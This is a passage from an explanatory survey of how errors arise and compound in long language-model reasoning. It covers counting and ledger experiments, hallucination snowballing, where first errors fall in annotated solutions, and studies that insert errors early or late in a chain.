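A single accuracy score combines everything a step requires. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored the parts separately. In the experiment, Qwen3-8B kept a ledger for 400 steps with reasoning switched off. For each record, the model wrote down how many records it had processed so far, copied a code and added two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to mark the record as a duplicate instead. The model's answers stayed in its context. In some runs, Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before every record.

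| Part of the step | Ordinary runs | With irrelevant text before each record |
|---|---|---|
| Counting the records | No errors in 8,000 steps | Errors in all 20 runs |
| Copying the code and adding | Roughly steady, at 0.4–0.5% per step | No clear change |
| Recognising duplicates | Error rate rises from 0.2% to 1.1% after step 200 | No clear change |

Much of the rise in duplicate errors comes from the task rather than a decline in reliability. A code can reappear after 150 or 300 steps only late in the run, and the model missed those repeats most often. For codes that reappeared after 5 or 40 steps, it missed 7 of 120 before step 200 and 4 of 100 afterwards. False alarms became more common, rising from 1 in 3,860 new records to 39 in 3,740. By then there were many more old codes to confuse a new one with, and the experiment cannot separate that from the effect of a longer context. Self-conditioning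 is probably not the main cause, since the rise remained when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind. However, this left only five late errors on each of the two computers he used.

The counter failed differently. Serval changed it once by 10, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. As in the bakery chain, each later step followed correctly from a wrong number. This is error propagation without self-conditioning, because the wrong number did not make the model worse at adding one.

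A reminder of the correct count before each record corrected the model's count within two steps. In 20 runs with the irrelevant text, the reminder also prevented every counter error, whereas 15 runs failed without the reminder and 19 failed with a neutral text of the same length in its place. However, the experimenter supplied the correct count, which a model working alone would have to find itself.

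Serval's counter stayed accurate in ordinary runs but the running sum of Sinha and colleagues did not, although the model carries both totals from step to step. Adding one only continues a visible pattern, whereas the sum requires a lookup and an addition of two-digit numbers on each turn. Accuracy also depends on what the model writes down. In *The Dichotomy Between Pattern Recognition and Step-by-Step Reasoning* (2026), models that wrote out every intermediate state got 86.6% of answers right, with a median chain of 852 tokens, while models that wrote a narration of 648 tokens got 43.8%. The less often the models stated the current state, the closer their accuracy came to that of models that did not reason at all.

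### Whether attention sets a limit

Guo and colleagues believe the problem has a more basic cause, which is that attention weakens as a chain grows. The twelve models they tested solved half of the puzzles about rearranging items at depths of between 19 and 31 moves, with the reasoning model o3-mini reaching the greatest depth. They calculate that attention can distinguish vastly more arrangements than the puzzles contain, so their argument depends on this weakening, which they measured only in part.

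Guo and colleagues tested this account against a rival one, in which models fail because they tend to produce chains of the wrong length. If the rival account were true, they expected training on chains of the right length to raise accuracy by at least 5 points, and a prompt encouraging longer reasoning to raise it by over 10. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,000 ideal solutions raised its accuracy by 0.9 points, and the prompt added 0.8.

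This evidence for an attention limit is weaker than it may seem. Guo and colleagues derived the rival predictions themselves, and Wu and colleagues, whose work they compare theirs with, never made them. Guo and colleagues also trained only one small model. When they just told the models how many moves the best solution takes, accuracy rose by 5.7 points on average, which would have passed the threshold they set for training. Even if the rival account is wrong, the explanation need not be an attention limit, because the deeper puzzles may just be harder to search.

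GPT-5's sum of 2,176 numbers rules out a general limit of 20 to 30 steps for models of this type, although GPT-5 was not among the twelve models. Tracking an arrangement of 16 items requires keeping track of more information than a single total does, so any such limit would at least have to depend on the task.

A constant error rate per step can explain some results. In *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark*, Chapra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested five older models without specialised reasoning training on tasks of 5 to 50 steps. They report that a constant rate explains more than 90% of the variance in accuracy on two of their three tasks. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had to update a set of variables, its fitted accuracy of 98.7% per step implied 52% accuracy at 50 steps, and the measured accuracy was 55%. The fit was much worse on a task about transforming a grid, where the fitted rate implied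 48% accuracy at 10 steps and less than 3% at 50, but Claude scored 25% and 10%.

A mixture of easy and hard problems would produce accuracy that falls steeply and then levels off. Answers that were correct by luck could also contribute to the leveling off, since 14.5% of the correct answers in the benchmark followed a wrong intermediate step. On the third task, where each new alliance or rivalry between agents changes many others, every model failed almost completely beyond five steps. Here too, the type of state mattered more than the number of steps.

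A constant rate of first errors is compatible with self-conditioning. Chapra and colleagues fitted the chance of completing a task without a mistake, and a model's mistakes cannot affect its later steps until it has made one. Self-conditioning can therefore explain why the turns after a mistake get worse, but not why Qwen3-32B made its first mistake so early in the running sum.

### Several right paths, and the chance to repair

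In all these tasks, a program can check each step because only one result is right. In most real work, several plans can succeed, and a step that differs from the expected one may be just as good. Steps also vary in difficulty, and their number depends on the plan. Sinha and colleagues point out that a better score on their task is necessary but not sufficient for doing long tasks reliably.

Their task accuracy also counts a run as failed if the model reports a wrong total, even if it corrects the total on the next turn. A programming agent that breaks a file, runs the tests and fixes the file has lost only a little time. The 15 turns of Qwen3-32B are therefore a poor guide to how long an agent can work on a real project. Mistakes in real tasks can also be harder to recover from, for example when nothing in the environment reveals them.

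Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning outside their own task by reading failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They judged that something similar had happened in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. These are estimates from reading. They had no runs with rewritten histories for comparison, so it is hard to tell whether an agent repeated a mistake because the mistake was in its context or because it never knew how to do the task.

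## False claims that lead to more false claims in long answers

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) uses the term snowballing for cases where an early false claim leads a model to make further false claims that it would otherwise not make. The paper introduced a way to test whether a model knew better when it made a false claim, by asking it about the claim on its own, in a new conversation. If the model rejects the claim there, a lack of knowledge cannot fully explain the original error.

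### False claims that a model can recognise

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions. The first set asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime. The second asks whether any US senator represented a given state and had studied at a given college. Each question in the third lists 12 one-way flights among 14 cities and asks whether they connect two of the cities. The correct answer is always yes in the first set and always no in the other two.

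ChatGPT and GPT-4 began over 95% of their replies with yes or no. A transformer probably cannot test a large number for primality, or trace a route through a list of flights, in the single pass that produces this first word, so the models were more or less guessing. ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83% wrong, and both went on to justify every wrong answer.

For example, GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. But 9677 is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. The false factorization is easy to reject without multiplying, since every multiple of 745 ends in 0 or 5. When asked in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered no.

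On average across the three sets, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%. ChatGPT's results ranged from 37% on the primes to 97% on the flights. The test has a weakness on the primes, where the right answer to every follow-up question was no, so a model that tends to say no would score well without recognising any errors. That tendency cannot explain the flight results, because GPT-4 wrongly said yes to 88% of the flight questions and then recognised the error in its own route in 94% of those cases.

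Adding "Let's think step by step" to the questions removed most of the errors, because the models no longer started with the answer. The average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing still occurred, but less often. GPT-4 got 58 of the 1,500 questions wrong, and in 55 of those cases it could identify its own claim as false. In one of ChatGPT's remaining failures, it wrote that three flights left city E when only two did, and then listed a third flight that did not exist.

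Zhang and colleagues suggest that models make these claims to stay consistent with what they have already written. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, offer a simpler account, in which some words in the context make certain later words more likely. In their example, mentioning that a singer never watched *The Lion King* makes a model more likely to name Elton John, because he wrote songs for the film. If this is right, a false claim leads to later errors because of the words it contains, and a true claim could do the same.

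The re-asking test shows that a model could have done better, but it doesn't show what the model would have written without the first false claim. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, tried to find out by replacing that claim. They collected 111 answers to obscure questions in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. A further error appeared in 92.5% of the original answers, but in only 48.1% when the researchers inserted the correct fact and let the model continue from there.

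However, inserting a different wrong fact reduced errors about as much as inserting the correct one. When asked the question separately, the models gave the right answer in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they were not supporting claims they could have identified as false. The drop in errors is also hard to interpret. Sadi and colleagues had selected answers in which the model built on its mistake, so almost any new continuation would probably have contained fewer errors. Their result doesn't contradict the 2023 one, because the questions in that study mostly led to false claims that the models could identify as false, while these concerned facts that the models almost always got wrong.

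### Accuracy by position in eleven models

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) looked for snowballing in ordinary factual answers. Eleven open models from the Qwen3, OLMo and Llama families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, wrote about people and other subjects with their reasoning switched off. A Claude model then split each answer into claims and checked them, usually by searching the web. The answers were longer than a one-line reply but shorter than a reasoning chain. The Qwen3 models' biographies contained between 4.5 and 8.3 claims on average.

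For each model and question set, Chakrabarti fitted a curve relating the chance that a claim is false to its position in the answer. The curve gives the relative rise, which is the increase in the false-claim rate from start to end divided by the rate at the start. For example, an increase from 10% to 25% is a relative rise of 150%. The increase was statistically significant in 30 of the 33 combinations of model and question set.

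The paper's main claim is that bigger models are less reliable, because the relative rise tends to grow with size. The table shows the Qwen3 models' results on LongFact++, which has 401 open-ended factual prompts. The rate at the end can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Qwen3 model | False at the start | Relative rise | False at the end | Growth in the odds of a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
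| 0.6B | 63.0% | 14% | 72% | 1.5 times |
| 1.7B | 38.3% | 49% | 57% | 2.1 times |
| 4B | 26.5% | 87% | 49% | 2.7 times |
| 8B | 21.2% | 97% | 42% | 2.7 times |
| 14B | 18.7% | 82% | 34% | 2.2 times |
| 32B | 11.1% | 153% | 28% | 3.1 times |

The relative rise in false claims is eleven times as large for the largest model as for the smallest, but the largest model makes far fewer false claims at both the start and the end of an answer. By the end, it is about as accurate as the 4B model is at the start.

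The relative rise also makes models that start with a high rate of false claims look better, because no rate can exceed 100%. A rate that starts at 63% can rise by at most 59%, while one that starts at 11% could rise by 800%. The paper's most striking figure is a 39-fold growth in the relative rise from a smaller to a larger Qwen3 model when writing biographies. The smaller model started with 90% false claims, so its rate could not have risen by more than 11%.

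Odds avoid this ceiling. The odds of a false claim are the chance that it is false divided by the chance that it is true, and the last column shows how much they grow from start to end. This growth increases with model size up to the 4B model, then shows no clear trend. Larger models also become less accurate as an answer goes on, and all but the smallest do so by a broadly similar amount. But larger models are no less reliable than smaller ones at any position.

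### What follows a false claim

False claims can become more common later in an answer without one leading to another, so Chakrabarti also compared claims that come right after a false claim with claims that come right after a true one. An answer about an unfamiliar subject may be false from beginning to end, which would make false claims follow each other even if none caused the next. To reduce this problem, Chakrabarti used only answers that contain both true and false claims.

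In these mixed answers, Qwen3-0.6B made a false claim 80% of the time after a false one and 74% after a true one, a ratio of 1.08. For Qwen3-8B the rates were 50% and 29%, a ratio of 1.71. The ratio rose steadily across the four models measured, but here too the larger model had a lower rate of false claims in both situations. Converting the rates to odds again removes most of the trend. The odds of a false claim were about 1.4 times as high after a false claim as after a true one in the smallest model, and 2.3 to 2.4 times as high in the other three.

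Studying only answers that mix true and false claims doesn't fully remove differences in difficulty. A biography may cover an actor's famous films accurately and then get several details of their childhood wrong, because the model knows little about that period. These errors would appear in a row without causing each other. This selection can also hide some snowballing, since it excludes answers in which every claim is false.

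### The proposed mechanism

Chakrabarti explains snowballing through disagreements between a model and a larger reference model. For each token that could come next, let δ be the logarithm of the model's probability minus the logarithm of the reference model's probability. A large positive δ means that the model favours a token that the reference model considers unlikely. Averaging over the tokens that the model might pick gives

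E[δ²] = (E[δ])² + Var(δ).

The first term reflects the average disagreement, and the second reflects how much it varies between tokens. When the variance is high, the two models may agree on most tokens, but the smaller model occasionally picks a token that the larger one would almost never choose, and then builds on it.

The equation holds for any variable quantity, so support for this mechanism has to come from measurements. At the first false claim in an answer, both the model's uncertainty and the spread of the disagreement (the square root of the variance) jump. In four Qwen3 models, the jump in uncertainty shrank by half within one token, and the jump in spread did so in three to five tokens, which is still less than a typical sentence. In the 8B model, the spread was 0.75 before the false claim, peaked at 1.51 and settled at 0.82. Such a small lasting increase can hardly by itself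 explain false claims much later in the answer.

To test whether the variance causes false claims, Chakrabarti reduced it while the smaller model was writing. Whenever the reference model strongly favoured a token that the smaller model underrated, the software adjusted the smaller model's probabilities for about two tokens. This lowered the variance without changing the average disagreement. In six models, the adjustment removed 35% to 74% of the false claims in the rest of the answer. In Qwen3-14B, the false-claim rate fell from 21.9% to 8.8%. Raising the variance did not help the four Qwen3 and OLMo models tested, so the benefit probably didn't come from just disturbing the text.

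The method needs a larger model running alongside the smaller one. The reductions are upper limits because Chakrabarti picked the best of several settings for each model after seeing the results. The method also intervened wherever the two models strongly disagreed in the rest of the answer, so it may have prevented each false claim separately rather than stopping one from leading to another.

A second version addressed this by acting only on the words between two consecutive false claims. It prevented 21% to 60% of the second false claims. But the experiment included only cases in which the second claim had been false, and the models generate text partly at random, so some of these claims would have been true on a second try even without the intervention. In Qwen3-8B's mixed answers, half of the claims that followed a false one were true. The intervention prevented 33% to 39% of the second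 false claims in that model, which is no more than a second try alone might have prevented.

If a model becomes confident again soon after its first false claim, a detector that relies only on the model's uncertainty should miss many of the later false claims. For example, a model that gives the wrong birthplace in a biography may then confidently describe a childhood there. Chakrabarti tested this with semantic entropy, a detector that compares 25 answers to the same prompt and gives a claim a high score if the answers disagree about it. False claims that directly followed another false claim scored 28% to 34% lower than the first false claim in an answer. They were also nearly four times as common.

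However, the test doesn't fit the explanation well. The 25 answers were new responses to the original prompt, so their agreement cannot come from commitment to the first false claim. The score is also low if most of the answers never mention the claim, which is likely for a minor detail. Because the comparison covers only false claims, it does not show whether the detector got worse at telling them apart from true ones.

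### Whether models state what they know best first

Later claims could also be less accurate because a model starts with the facts it knows best and then runs out of them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, call this facts exhaustion and consider it the main cause. When they asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, the share of true claims fell from 94.5% in 100-word biographies to 90.5% in 500-word ones.

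They then tested three possible causes. To see whether errors spread, they made a detail in the first sentence false, such as the date of birth, and let GPT-4o continue. Of the later claims, 91.2% were true after the false sentence and 90.8% after the original one. To test the effect of context length, they had GPT-4o write a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on their early life. Lengthening the first section from 100 to about 400 words lowered the accuracy of the second by only 0.2 percentage points.

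A final experiment compared 400 words on one topic with 200 words on each of two topics. Covering two topics raised accuracy by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. Facts exhaustion predicts this result, since the model needs fewer facts about each topic.

The evidence against snowballing is weaker than the evidence for exhaustion. A wrong date of birth affects few other claims in a biography, but a wrong profession would affect many, as would a wrong number in a calculation. Zhao and colleagues also found a correlation of about 0.1 between errors in neighbouring claims, which they describe as weak. But when errors are rare, a small correlation can mean a large relative increase in risk. If 9% of claims are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that a claim is false about 18% of the time after a false one and 8% after a true one. This ratio of more than two is higher than any Chakrabarti reports for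 mixed answers.

Links between neighbouring claims are still unlikely to explain a steady decline in accuracy. Qwen3-8B's claims were false 50% of the time after a false claim and 29% of the time after a true one. With these rates, the two-state formula for recovery predicts that the false-claim rate levels off at 37% within about three claims. In Chakrabarti's biographies, the rate kept rising roughly in a straight line to the end. Something else must have been changing gradually, and it is plausible that the facts became more obscure.

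One way to test exhaustion is to fix the order in which the model gives facts. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, tested 16 models (1 to 12 billion parameters) on 600 prompts that each asked for five facts. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact to 30.1% for the fifth. The models could not have caused this drop by giving their best-known facts first. However, another model wrote the questions from Wikipedia articles and may have put the most basic ones first.

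Obaid ul Islam and colleagues also found that right and wrong answers came in runs. Accuracy was 57% after four right answers in a row and 24% after three wrong ones. They interpret this as snowballing, but half of the prompts were about very popular Wikipedia pages and half about very obscure ones. Mixing easy and hard topics would produce such runs even if no answer affected the next.

Accuracy also declines on tasks that require hardly any knowledge. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) used a task where each letter of a DNA sequence has a fixed partner. They edited models' earlier output and found that wrong letters made later ones less accurate. Length had a separate effect, but 95% of it appeared within about the first 67 letters.

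A model that summarises a document cannot run out of facts in the same way, because the document supplies them. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon et al., 2025) measured how well the source supported each part of a summary, on a scale from 0 to 1. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, its score fell from 0.76 in the first fifth of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Summarising a document in pieces and merging the results removed most of the drop.

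Mistral-7B showed no consistent decline, and for articles of about 7,000 tokens its score rose from 0.82 to 0.85. Scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and then recovered. Summaries therefore do not have to get less accurate towards the end. In *From Single to Multi*, a 2024 study of multi-document summaries, earlier bullet points were more accurate overall. Among the first three, however, later points were more accurate, because the opening points were often broad statements.

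*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) found that accuracy stayed high throughout ordinary long answers, but it measured accuracy as the share of true claims up to each point. This running average understates late drops in accuracy. If 95% of the first 20 claims and 80% of the next 10 are true, the average falls only to 90%.

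## Where first errors fall in marked reasoning transcripts

No program can check every step of a solution to an olympiad problem, so researchers have people or other models read it and mark the wrong steps. Most collections of these marked solutions contain mistakes that models made themselves, not ones that experimenters inserted. First errors usually come early in the marked solutions, but most of the solutions are short, so they provide little evidence about how reliable late steps are.

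### How the marking works

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems from twelve open models for *ProcessBench*. Another model divided the solutions into steps of similar size. Experts with doctoral-level training then looked for the earliest wrong step, using a reference solution. Three experts read each solution, and up to two more joined if they disagreed. In about 30% of cases, no three experts agreed, and the researchers discarded the solution.

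They recorded only the first error because it is unclear how to judge the steps after it. A later step may calculate correctly with a wrong number, as in the bakery example. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026), for which people labeled every action in 1,000 agent runs, uses a different rule. Once an agent makes a mistake, every action that depends on it counts as wrong until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated subtask. The rule helps people label steps consistently, but it makes late steps look worse.

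Readers often disagree about where a solution first goes wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), six people read 18 solutions to hard physics problems. Pairs of readers agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% of the time on the exact step, and 64% of the time to within one step. Collections also differ in what they count as an error. Zheng and colleagues count a missing justification if the solution needs it, whereas Yeadon and colleagues do not mark a plausible claim as false just because its proof is missing.

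Readers can also mark the wrong place. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) points out that the first visible inconsistency may come several steps after the mistake that caused it. When models do the marking, one false alarm can also lead to others. In a case described in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a checking system wrongly rejected an early statement about sums of consecutive integers, which led it to flag 18 steps in a row. Such knock-on flags made up 44% of the system's false alarms. A chart of these flags would show a cluster of late errors that did not exist.

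### The positions in the main collections

In ProcessBench, a large share of first errors fall in steps 1 to 4 for GSM8K (school problems) and MATH (competition problems), and in steps 2 to 6 for the olympiad-level OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) found a similar peak at steps 3 to 5 in mathematical solutions by 14 models and concluded that early mistakes are the main cause of failure.

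*MPBench* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that errors peak at step 4. However, GPT-4o inserted these errors into correct solutions, so the peak shows where GPT-4o placed them and is not evidence of where models make mistakes in their own reasoning.

The position of the first error varies more in agent runs. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* (2026) examined 116 AI science agent runs that contained an error and found that the first error came at the first tool call in 68% of them. It attributes this partly to the test set-up. Fan and colleagues found that agents answering questions tend to go wrong at the start, while agents in tool-heavy tasks tend to fail later by violating a policy.

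Most of these chains are much shorter than those of reasoning models. DeltaBench, the dataset from *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), has 1,236 chains from DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models, with an average length of 4,418 tokens. GPT-4 divided each chain into sections, about 16 on average, and people marked every section. The paper breaks the errors down by type but not by position. It also reports that early sections mostly analyse the problem, that reflection and checking become more common later, and that conclusions appear mostly near the end. Even a clear difference between early and late error rates could therefore come from the kind of work in those sections rather than their position. The rates would also be too high, because He and colleagues selected chains that automatic checks had judged likely to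 be wrong.

### From counts to rates

A chart of error positions shows how many first errors fall on each step, but not how many chains could have made one there. That number falls as chains make their first error or end. The per-step error rate, which statisticians call a hazard rate, is the number of first errors at a step divided by the number of chains that reach the step without an earlier error. The table shows this calculation with invented counts for 1,000 chains.

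| Step | Chains still at risk | First errors | Error rate | Chains that end here without an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0 |
| 2 | 900 | 90 | 10% | 110 |
| 3 | 700 | 77 | 11% | 223 |
| 4 | 400 | 48 | 12% | 152 |
| 5 | 200 | 26 | 13% | 74 |
| 6 | 100 | 14 | 14% | 86 |

Three quarters of the first errors fall in the first three steps, and the count drops from 100 at step 1 to 14 at step 6. The error rate rises, however, because only a tenth of the chains reach step 6 without an earlier error.

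ProcessBench allows part of this calculation. Zheng and colleagues show the error positions only in a chart, but they report how many solutions have at least 5, 10 and 15 steps. Combining their figures for solutions with and without errors gives these shares.

| Problem set | At least 5 steps | At least 10 steps | At least 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 60% | 3% | 0.3% |
| MATH | 72% | 14% | 3% |
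| OlympiadBench | 92% | 32% | 9% |
| Omni-MATH | 90% | 27% | 7% |

First errors would become rare after step 10 in all four sets even if late steps were much less reliable than early ones. On OlympiadBench, 316 of the 1,000 solutions have a tenth step. Of these, 92 contain no error, and an unknown number of the other 224 went wrong before step 10. If ten first errors fell on step 10, the error rate there could be as low as 3% (10 of 316) if none of the other 214 had gone wrong earlier, or as high as 10% (10 of 102) if all of them had.

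Even exact counts would not give the error rates of unselected solutions. Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong answers, which overstates the error rate where models are usually right. This selection can also change how the error rate varies by step, because solutions with errors tend to be longer. Pooling easy and hard problems lowers the rate at later steps, as in the earlier example of mixed problems.

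Comparing models by their share of correct steps can mislead for a similar reason. In AgentProcessBench, the small model Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it stopped early on difficult tasks, before one mistake could lead to a series of others.

*seqBench* (2025) found that the first error tended to come earlier in longer problems. If every step had the same error rate in short and long problems, first errors would on average come later in the long ones, which have more late steps. The error rate must therefore have been higher from early on in the longer problems.

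*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports counts consistent with this. In one task, a model updates a number at each step using coefficients from a list. Steps 19 to 24 produced 14 first errors when the task had 24 steps and 100 when it had 48. Unless about seven times as many of the longer chains reached those steps without an error, the error rate at the same position was higher in the longer task. In many of the errors, the model seems to have read a neighbouring list entry. Across all task lengths and steps, an entry one or two places away would explain 727 of 1,066 first errors, but an entry five or six places away would explain 402, so some of these matches are probably coincidence. The results don't show whether the longer list or the longer chain caused the extra errors.

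### What a first error leaves out

Collections that stop at the first error cannot show whether that error makes later ones more likely, because they don't mark any steps after it. Guo and colleagues checked every step in their puzzles and found an error rate of 3.1% after a correct step and 8.9% after a wrong one. As with runs of false claims in long answers, differences in difficulty could explain part of this gap.

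A first error may also leave the final answer correct. In ProcessBench, the share of correctly answered solutions that contained an error was 3.5% for GSM8K, 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Yeadon and colleagues examined 24 such cases among 237 physics solutions. In eight, the model repaired the error or made it in an attempt it later abandoned. Seven errors concerned side remarks, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer through an argument that failed.

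Abandoned attempts are particularly common in long chains. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that about 89% of DeepSeek-R1's wrong steps on AIME problems did not feed into its final answer. The first error in such a chain may therefore come long before the mistake that makes the final answer wrong.

Some chains may go wrong without an obvious error. Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, had GPT-5 read 4,800 solutions by models without special reasoning training. Between 50% and 83% of the wrong solutions, depending on the model and problem set, showed patterns such as repetition or drifting off topic. Kim and colleagues argue that these chains often move away from the right answer while each step still seems to fit the last. However, the experts who marked ProcessBench found an error in more than 99% of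 solutions with wrong answers. They could see the right answer, which makes a hidden mistake easier to find but may also have encouraged them to settle on some step. The chains that Kim and colleagues describe may contain mistakes, but nothing that would help the model notice them.

### Whether the first step decides the outcome

Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* that the first step influences the final answer more than any other. They had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Qwen3-8B, write 64 chains for each of 60 AIME questions, and counted a new step wherever the model wrote "Alternatively". A first step is therefore more like a whole first attempt. In a test set they later built by the same method, first steps averaged 1,355 tokens.

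Liao and colleagues cut each chain after the first step, made the model answer at once, and counted the step as correct if this provisional answer was right, so no one marked the steps themselves. When the provisional answer was wrong, the accuracy of the final answer was 40% lower on average, apparently in percentage points. The correlation between first-step and final results was 0.60, so the first step's result accounts for about 36% of the variation in final results.

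This method does not distinguish a mistake from unfinished work. A first step in which every sentence is true still counts as incorrect if it does not reach the answer. One published example, about colouring the sides of a 2 × 2 grid of squares, lists two mistakes in the first step. One is the assumption that each square shares two of its sides with other squares, which is true, and the other is an unnecessary abstraction.

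Differences in difficulty could also produce the correlation. Liao and colleagues removed questions that a model always or never got right and sorted the rest into three groups by difficulty. The gap was 43% in the hardest group and 33% in the easiest, so difficulty is unlikely to explain all of it. But the groups are wide, and a question that a model solves 5% of the time is in the same group as one it solves 30% of the time. Liao and colleagues had 64 attempts at each question, so they could have run a stricter test by comparing attempts at the same question.

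Liao and colleagues then tested whether errors in the first step cause wrong final answers. They took the summary from the end of a correct chain, changed its final answer by 1 or 10, and inserted it as the first step of a new chain, followed by "Alternatively". DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time with the unchanged summary and 28.5% with the altered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 71.4% and 37.0%.

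The test shows that a wrong answer near the start can mislead a model, but the altered text is a nearly complete solution, unlike an ordinary first step. A model could fail simply by reusing the number it was given without checking it. The DeepSeek model probably did little checking, since it wrote only about 1,100 more tokens after the altered summary, compared with about 8,100 for Qwen3-8B.

A second test used wrong first steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had produced itself. Liao and colleagues kept the 53 questions on which neither that model nor a larger one from the same family had recovered from the wrong step. They then compared eight models' scores with and without the wrong step. Seven lost 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points, or roughly two to six questions, and the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, lost none.

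These losses are much smaller than the 40% gap in the natural chains, even though the selection favoured steps that are hard to recover from. Part of the difference may come from the difficulty of the questions, since the best model solved only 47.2% of them and the others solved fewer, which limited how far accuracy could fall. Still, a bad first attempt most likely does some damage but is mainly a sign that the question is hard for the model.

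Difficulty also mattered more than position in an experiment in which Jia and Mu altered reasoning steps. When they altered a late step, with three or four steps remaining, the error led to a wrong answer in 38.1% of cases on hard reasoning puzzles but only 4.8% on school arithmetic. Liao and colleagues never altered a later step in the same way as the first, so their tests cannot show that an error in the first step does more harm than the same error further on.

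## Experiments that insert an error early or late in the chain

Researchers can measure how much harm an error does at each position by inserting the same kind of error at several points in a chain. They usually follow Jia and Mu's method, altering one step of a chain that had led to a right answer and having the model continue from there. In the bakery chain, for example, the model would see "65 ÷ 5 = 15 bags" and write the last two steps. In other experiments, they leave the later steps in place and ask the model only for the answer.

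The drop in accuracy after inserting an error at a given position is an estimate of how much harm an error does there, not how often models make errors there. Errors do the most harm late in the chain in some experiments and early in others.

### Late errors in short chains

Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*, report that late errors do the most damage, a pattern they call late-stage fragility. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model without reasoning training, on GSM8K. A numeric error changed a number slightly, and a symbolic error replaced an operation with its inverse, such as plus with minus. The model then continued from the altered step.

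| Steps in the chain | Altered step | Type of error | Accuracy without the error | Accuracy with it | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | Numeric | 95.8% | 81.1% | 14.6 |
| 4 | 3 | Numeric | 95.8% | 66.2% | 29.6 |
| 4 | 4 | Numeric | 95.8% | 44.1% | 51.7 |
| 3 | 2 | Symbolic | 96.2% | 78.3% | 17.9 |
| 3 | 3 | Symbolic | 96.2% | 39.4% | 56.8 |
| 2 | 2 | Symbolic | 98.9% | 54.9% | 44.0 |

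A symbolic error at step 2 lowered the score by 18 points when another step followed and by 44 points when step 2 was the last. The number of steps remaining therefore seems to matter more than the number already taken. In the four-step chains, each additional remaining step roughly halved the drop, as if the model had an even chance of correcting the error at every step.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model commits to its line of reasoning as the chain goes on and stops checking it. A simpler explanation is that the last step of a short chain contains the answer. In their example, a baker has 90 cookies and bakes 30 more. The altered step gives the total as 115, so the model only needs to repeat that number.

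The paper's figures are also inconsistent. An appendix gives losses of 59.9, 60.5 and 61.7 points for numeric errors at steps 2, 3 and 4, which are much larger than the losses in the main results and hardly depend on position. The main results do get some indirect support from the paper's correction method, ASCoT, which checks late steps more strictly than early ones. With Llama-3.1-8B, ASCoT solved 86.9% of GSM8K problems, compared with 84.3% when it weighted all steps equally.

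Two later papers also found more harm from late errors. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) disturbed AI agents working on scientific problems over several turns. Moving the disturbance from early to late raised the average loss of accuracy from 3.4% to 9.6% for one kind of disturbance, from 3.7% to 10.9% for a second and from 30.6% to 37.3% for a third. The paper suggests that late disturbances leave less opportunity to check and recover. In *Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (2026), medical reasoning received a quality score of 0.477 when its second half was wrong and 0.540 when its first half was wrong. That gap may exist because evaluators give more weight to what they read last.

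### Recovery in long chains

A much larger experiment on reasoning models had the opposite result. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open models on 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems. They interrupted each model's own chain at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and had the model continue each altered chain eight times, for a total of 2.9 million continuations.

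Three of the changes could mislead the model: a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain about an unrelated topic. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other two were meant to preserve the meaning, by adding a correct step from another model or paraphrasing the whole chain so far.

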